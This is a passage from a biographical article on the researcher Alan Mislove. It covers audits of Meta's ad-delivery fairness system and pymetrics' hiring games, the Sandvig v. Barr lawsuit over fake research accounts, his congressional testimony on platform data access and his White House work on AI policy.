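Meta met every target, and Guidehouse's calculations matched the company's exactly. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and it ran no ads of its own to check the underlying counts. It did use artificial data to test how Meta's sampling and privacy protections might affect the results.

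Imana and colleagues, again including Korolova, ran ads for products such as golf and hair care. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which turned the system on, and once undeclared. Without the system, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance was mostly small even without the system.

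The team could not see Meta's baseline, so it estimated one by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system on. This assumes that the system meets its target on average, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. Even so, the hair-care ad's audience changed substantially, and was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

Meta passed the cost of the correction on to advertisers. For the same budget, ads with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six runs of the hair-care ad, the audience was more balanced, but both of the groups being compared saw less of the ad. Imana and colleagues found that splitting an ad's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less.

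They also found weaknesses in the settlement. Its targets count impressions instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also give a small ad the same weight as a huge one. The settlement allows up to 19% of ads with over 1,000 impressions to exceed the 10% limit for race. Using political ads as a stand-in, the team calculated that if Meta exempted the largest 19%, about 79% of all impressions would go uncorrected. The settlement would allow this, but the team did not find that Meta had done it.

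Meta extended the system to job and credit ads voluntarily, without agreeing to any targets. When the team declared the hair-care ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55 to 60% Black, close to the result without the system. The test used only one ad, run three times in each category, but it suggests that much of the system's effect came from the legal targets.

The Justice Department announced in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* that the court's oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. The settlement required Meta to run the system only until then. Public reporting had slowed well before that date. In January 2026, the prosecutors' page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025), still listed its last update as January 24, 2025.

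### The pymetrics audit

Guidehouse had to rely on Meta's totals, and the academics had to rely on test ads. But Mislove, Christo Wilson and two doctoral students could read the source code when they audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes this cooperative audit, which Wilson led.

pymetrics screened job applicants with 12 short computer games based on psychological studies. An employer would first have 50 to 100 of its best current workers play them. pymetrics then trained a model to tell these workers' play apart from that of a comparison group, chosen from its database of over two million players to resemble the likely applicants. Applicants played the same games, and the model scored them on how closely they resembled the successful workers. Typically, pymetrics marked the top 30% as "highly recommended",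 the next 20% as "recommended" and the rest as "not recommended".

The company withheld race and gender from the training data. Before using a model, it also tested it on more than 10,000 earlier players who had volunteered their race and gender, and compared the share of each group that passed. It applied the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US hiring guidelines that flags possible discrimination if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If a model selects 30% of men and 27% of women, the ratio is 27 ÷ 30, or 90%, and the model passes. If it selects only 21% of women, the ratio falls to 70% and it fails. pymetrics searched for a combination of game measurements that predicted well and passed the rule, and did not release a model if it couldn't find one.

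The auditors spent a day with pymetrics staff and received internal documents and eight of the notebooks (files of code and notes) that the company's data scientists used to build models. One was a blank template and seven came from finished projects, one of which included its full data. At the end, the auditors watched an employee build and release a model, to check that the code they had studied was the code in use.

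The auditors asked whether the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and whether models used race or gender directly. They also asked whether a client could trick the system into approving a biased model, whether human error could let one through, and whether pymetrics's data cleaning could make the test results misleading. They found that the code applied the rule correctly and that the training data contained no race, gender or obvious substitutes such as ZIP codes. They also fed the system manipulated data, as a dishonest client might, but could not produce a biased model that passed the tests.

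Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the tests and releasing a biased model. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors judged these safeguards reasonable. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that pymetrics "passed the audit", subject to the limitations they had stated.

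### The dispute over company-funded audits

pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of its employees are co-authors of the published study. An auditor in that position has an obvious reason to please the client. Wilson and colleagues acknowledged the problem and took several precautions. The money went to Northeastern University as a grant, and all of it arrived before the auditors delivered their findings. They kept their tests secret from the company and published the contract and budget. They could publish bad results, after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem they found. The company's employees helped with the background and discussion in the paper but, according to the auditors, did not materially write or change the audit's methods or results.

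The auditors also defended taking the money. They argued that if only unpaid audits counted as independent, few people could afford to do them, and universities would be using graduate students' labour for free. This is a fair point about who can do audits, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. The precautions made it harder for pymetrics to suppress or alter a bad result, but did less to limit its influence over which questions the auditors asked.

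Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or to examine combinations of race and gender. Testing race and gender only separately can miss large disparities. Suppose that equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply, and a model selects 20% of the Black men, 40% of the Black women, 40% of the white men and 20% of the white women. The selection rate is 30% for Black applicants, white applicants, men and women, so the model passes even though Black men are half as likely to be selected as white men. The audit also left out models customised for particular clients and the checks that pymetrics ran after a model was in use.

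The largest gap was that nobody tested whether the games predict job performance. The auditors said that, as computer scientists, they were not qualified to judge this. MIT Technology Review's *Auditors Are Testing Hiring Algorithms for Bias, but There's No Easy Fix* (2021) raised the same concern about hiring audits in general, and *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) argues that such audits often take the tool's competence for granted. A lottery would almost always pass the four-fifths rule if enough people applied, even though it would not help employers identify good workers. The older alternatives have problems too. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that employers have used cognitive tests for decades despite strong evidence of racial bias and fairly weak evidence that the tests work.

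The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) reported that HireVue, a rival company that sells software for assessing job candidates, had promoted its audit in a press release. The release quoted the paid auditor's finding that HireVue's predictions "work as advertised" on fairness, but the audit had covered only a test for early-career candidates. Critics called it a PR stunt, and HireVue replied that it had made the full report public. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) found that there was still no accepted standard for an AI audit. Three companies each said they had been audited, though pymetrics had hired computer scientists to test its engineering, HireVue had hired consultancies, and Humanly had used a contractor to check its chatbot's vocabulary.

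pymetrics went on to cite the Northeastern audit in the debate over a New York City law on bias audits for hiring software. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Frida Polli of pymetrics, one of the study's co-authors, welcomed the law as a possible "big moment" for regulating the field. By February 2023, a pymetrics (2023) white paper on the website of Harver, another hiring-software company, was still promising clients that pymetrics corrected every algorithm for bias before use and checked it again on real applicants. The Northeastern team had not audited those later checks.

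## Researchers' access to platforms, the White House post and his views on accountability

To test a hiring website for bias, researchers usually have to create fake accounts. The sites Mislove wanted to study all banned these in their terms of service. The US Justice Department took the view that knowingly breaking such terms could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law. In June 2016, Mislove and four other plaintiffs sued the government over it.

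### The lawsuit over test accounts

The case became known as *Sandvig v. Barr*, after Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and William Barr, the last attorney general named as defendant. The other plaintiffs were Mislove, Christo Wilson, Karrie Karahalios of the University of Illinois, and the publisher of the news site The Intercept. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented all the plaintiffs.

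The disputed part of the CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. This provision applies to nearly every computer on the internet. A first offence carries up to a year in prison and later ones up to ten, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), the first of two main rulings in the case. The maximum for a first offence rises to five years if the person acted for financial gain, was furthering another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000.

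Investigators have long used false identities to find discrimination offline. They might send two people who differ only in race to apply for the same flat, then compare the landlord's answers. Mislove and Wilson planned an online version for job sites. They would use bots to collect the profiles of a random sample of real job seekers, to learn the make-up of the pool. They would then open fake employer accounts, search for candidates and record the order in which the site ranked them. Finally, they would create fictitious candidates and have them apply for fictitious jobs. If two candidates had the same experience but the site kept ranking the woman below the man, gender would be the likely reason. The researchers would use the job titles to warn real people not to apply, and would delete everything afterwards. Sandvig and Karahalios planned a similar test of property websites, using bots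 that browsed in ways associated with people of a particular race.

The plaintiffs argued that the law, as the government read it, violated their rights to free speech and to petition the government. They also called it unconstitutionally vague and said it let private companies decide what counted as a crime. The government replied that the plaintiffs faced no real threat of prosecution and that the right to free speech did not entitle them to use a private company's website against its wishes.

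Judge John Bates thought the threat of prosecution was real enough for the lawsuit to go ahead. Mislove testified that he was very worried about exposing his students to that risk. A senior Justice Department official did not expect the department to prosecute such research but would not call it impossible, and the department never promised not to prosecute.

In March 2018 Bates ruled that the CFAA was narrower than either side had assumed. It restricted which information a person accessed, not why they wanted it or what they did with it. Recording data that any visitor could see was therefore legal under the CFAA, even if the person used a bot and the site's terms forbade it. But Bates thought that fake accounts did break the law, because they would show Mislove and Wilson information reserved for account holders. He dismissed every claim except Mislove and Wilson's argument that punishing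 them for harmless false statements would violate their right to free speech. He found this claim plausible but did not yet decide it.

Two years later Bates changed his mind about fake accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he held that a person accesses a computer without authorization only by getting past an "authentication gate", a check that the user has a right to the information. Logging in with a stolen password would be unauthorized access, but opening an account under an invented name would not be if the site gives an account to anyone who signs up.

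Bates reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and are mostly unread, so they do not give people fair warning that they may be committing a crime. Enforcing them through criminal law would also risk turning "each webmaster into his own legislature". He added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law narrowly, especially when a broader reading might violate the Constitution. Since the research plan was not a crime, he did not need to rule on free speech, and he dismissed the case as moot.

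On his website, Mislove says the suit "successfully challenged the constitutionality of the CFAA for online anti-discrimination research". This is not quite right, because Bates avoided the constitutional question by deciding that the law did not cover the research. The plaintiffs still got much of what they wanted. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, also counted the ruling as a win for the researchers.

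### What *Van Buren* changed

The researchers appealed despite winning. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s case page, *Sandvig v. Barr*, the ruling was one judge's opinion, and no court order stopped the government from prosecuting them if it still disagreed. They then asked the appeals court to wait while the Supreme Court considered *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a Georgia police officer who had taken money to look up a licence plate. The officer was allowed to use the police database, but not for that purpose.

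In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the officer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. People break this part of the law if they enter a part of the system that is off limits to them, but not if they open a file they are allowed to open, even for a bad reason. The ACLU saw the ruling as confirming its victory and dropped the appeal. In a comment that Northeastern University lists among his press appearances, Mislove said that he and his colleagues had been unsure how much legal risk they were taking.

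The Supreme Court left some of that uncertainty unresolved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision but pointed to a footnote in which the justices declined to say whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract or written policy can too. A website might therefore argue that its ban on fake accounts limits who may access the site, not just what they may do there. The rest of the opinion makes that argument harder to win, because the majority worried about a reading of the law that would make it a crime to use a pseudonym on Facebook. In May 2022, the Justice Department also changed its charging policy to say that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites was not enough by itself to justify federal charges, though this protects researchers only as long as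 the department keeps the policy.

A company can still increase a researcher's legal risk by sending a letter that withdraws permission to use its site. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a federal appeals court held that breaking Facebook's terms did not violate the CFAA, but that continuing to use the site after receiving such a letter did. Bates left this question open because no website had sent Mislove or Wilson such a letter. He also did not decide whether researchers may use false or borrowed business details to pass a site's checks on employers. Wilson had once used borrowed details on the jobs site CareerBuilder, but both men told the court that they did not plan to do this in future.

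Both rulings concerned a criminal law, and Bates noted that breaking terms of service could still have consequences under civil law. A company can also close a researcher's account without suing.

### The case he made to Congress

On September 28, 2021, Mislove testified at a House subcommittee hearing on access to social media data. He argued that the public needs independent research on platforms but that researchers cannot get the data for it. He said companies were making the problem worse and that Congress could fix it by requiring them to release more data.

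Companies can keep their internal research private. In his written testimony, Mislove mentioned reports that Facebook had held back a document showing that the top-performing story on its platform was COVID-19 misinformation. Outside researchers did not have the companies' reason to withhold findings, and their work sometimes helped the companies. Besides the Uber bug, his group had privately told Facebook about several ways a malicious advertiser could extract users' private data, and the company fixed them.

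The data Facebook released voluntarily had large gaps. Its public Ad Library gave the cost of each political ad only as a broad range and did not say whom the advertiser had targeted. For other kinds of ads, including those for jobs and housing, it gave no figures on cost or audience. A separate data set covered targeting, but only for political ads from one three-month period, and it left out ads with fewer than 100 impressions, which Mislove thought were probably a large share of the total. Researchers needed Facebook's approval to use this data set and could not share it with colleagues, which made it harder for others to check their work.

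Mislove also accused platforms of being actively hostile to researchers. Facebook had recently blocked the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads, and had threatened the European group AlgorithmWatch with legal action over a study of Instagram. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy, though both projects relied on volunteers who had agreed to share their data. Facebook also criticised a study of misinformation for counting who had engaged with posts instead of who had seen them, though it did not release the figures researchers would have needed to count viewers.

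His most specific request, which came from the Facebook ad experiments, was for platforms to publish the demographic make-up of both the audience an advertiser targeted and the audience that saw the ad. If only 20% of the people who saw a job ad were women, for example, a targeted audience that was also 20% women would show that the imbalance came from the advertiser's choices, while one that was 50% women would show that it arose during delivery. At the time, Facebook published demographics only for the people who saw a political ad, and Google published them only for the people the advertiser had targeted, so neither company's figures could separate the two causes.

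The two figures together would not fully explain a gap, because women might have used the platform less that week or other advertisers might have outbid the employer to reach them. But regulators could use the figures to pick out, from millions of real ads, the ones that deserved a closer look, something researchers cannot do by buying their own ads.

He opposed a single rule for all data, because an ad has a budget and a target audience while an ordinary post has neither. He also wanted companies to release more about who sees content, since most existing tools covered only which content was popular. He said researchers already had procedures for protecting the privacy of the people they study and could apply them here. He did not go into detail, although the risk depends a good deal on what companies release. A table of how many men and women saw an ad reveals much less than a record of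 what each user saw.

The companies would still be producing the numbers, which is a harder problem. Mislove had warned that Facebook once gave academics faulty data, and a legal duty to publish figures does not guarantee that they are right. Test ads and recruited users would still be useful for checking them.

Mislove endorsed two bills. The Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act would have required companies to check their algorithms for bias and correct any they found. The Social Media DATA Act would have made social media companies keep a detailed library of ads, open to researchers and regulators. Neither had become law when the 117th Congress ended in January 2023.

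Access through the companies' own tools then got worse in some respects. Twitter, now X, ended researchers' free access to its data feed in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, and directed researchers to a replacement they had to apply to use. Mislove had told Congress that CrowdTangle was reportedly being broken up. By contrast, the European Union's Digital Services Act has allowed approved researchers since October 2025 to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society.

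Researchers can also collect data without the platforms' help. The National Internet Observatory, a project at Northeastern, asks volunteers to install a browser extension or phone app that records what they see and do online. It is led by David Lazer, who worked with Mislove on the search and shopping audits. Other researchers can apply to study the data, which spreads the high cost of recruiting volunteers over many studies. Unlike data from test accounts, the volunteers' data shows what real users see. The other difficulties with volunteers that Mislove described to Congress remain.

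### Two jobs in the White House

In January 2023 Mislove moved to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. Stening (2023) reported in *Northeastern professor headed to White House's Office of Science Technology Policy* that he would be assistant director for data and democracy for one year. He stayed for about 19 months. By ConPro, a 2024 workshop on technology and consumer protection, he was deputy US chief technology officer for privacy, and he held that title when he left in August 2024.

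OSTP's best-known document on algorithms came out before he arrived. It published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, when the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler was assistant director for data and democracy. The Blueprint has five principles:

- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- People should have control over their data and protection from abusive uses of it.
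- People should know when an automated system is in use and how it affects them.
- People should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a human who can fix problems.

Mislove told Stening that the Blueprint set out "guidelines and ideal properties we would want in automated systems". It was not binding on companies or government agencies.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had more force within the government. NULab, a Northeastern research centre that Mislove belongs to, published an English version of the introduction to his *El País* interview, which credits him with contributing to the order. Neither version specifies which parts he worked on. He told Pérez Colomé in the interview that one of the main things he and his colleagues worked on was how the government should use AI. They wanted agencies to tell people when an algorithm made a decision that could harm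 them, and to give them a way to appeal.

Suppose an agency uses software to flag suspicious benefit claims and stops someone's payments as a result. Without notice, the person may never learn that software was involved and so may not know what to challenge. Even if they do know, that won't get the payments back unless they can appeal. An outside audit can show that a system treats one group worse on average, but it can seldom correct a mistake about one person.

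In a March 2024 memorandum, the White House budget office made notice and appeal mandatory for many government uses of AI. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the budget office replaced the memorandum that April. The new version kept human review and a chance to appeal for the uses of AI that affect people most. It dropped the separate requirement to notify people of decisions against them, so some may not know they have anything to appeal.

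In March 2023 the White House also published a national strategy for analysing sensitive data without exposing the people it describes. This was within Mislove's field, but he had been at the White House for only about two months, so much of the work was probably done before he arrived. He has also been a senior privacy expert at the Federal Trade Commission, which reached the $5 billion privacy settlement with Facebook. His website gives no dates for this job, but it is not listed under professional experience in his CV from about 2022, which suggests that he took it later.

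### His views since leaving government

The *El País* interview appeared in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election, when many people were asking whether X had helped him win. Mislove had seen a chart suggesting that X recommended more right-wing content, and he thought it could well be accurate. But he said the difference did not mean that the algorithm was to blame, because right-wing users might be posting more, in which case even a neutral algorithm would show more of their posts. He said he did not know which explanation was true and that it would take an experiment to find out.

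He took the same approach to the common suspicion that phones listen to conversations to choose ads. People notice the one ad that matches something they said and forget the many remarks that no ad followed. Colleagues of his had tested phone apps for secret recording and found none, though they did catch apps doing other "horrible" things. A match can also occur because data companies work out who lives together, so one partner's search may lead to ads on the other's phone.

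Mislove still worried about the power of platforms. He told Pérez Colomé that algorithms could be crucial to the future of democracy, because many people now get their news from services such as X and TikTok. He said voters need to hear the arguments on both sides, but the algorithms choose whatever will keep each person on the platform longest. His experiments on political ads give some support to this concern about how platforms design their feeds. Asked whether algorithms change people's opinions, he said he did not think anyone really knew, and that he studied the algorithms more than their effects on people.

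He also worried about an imbalance of knowledge. Most users know that an algorithm sorts their feed, he said, but not how much data their phones collect or how much money companies spend refining the results. He expected personalisation to keep spreading as companies gathered more data. In comments on McDonald's use of AI to learn how much customers will pay, which Northeastern University lists among his press appearances, he said that consumers find the practice "very unfair" and feel ripped off.

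Pérez Colomé asked Mislove whether he felt more fear or hope about the next five years. Mislove replied that he would have been more pessimistic five years earlier, because people had no idea what was going on. Now the public was more aware and governments were seriously engaging with the subject, which gave him hope that they would find a balance within five or ten years. His pessimistic answer was that governments will struggle to keep up because the technology moves so fast and the companies are so powerful. His own audits had run into the same problem on a smaller scale. The AI order he had worked on lasted less than 15 months before a new president withdrew it.
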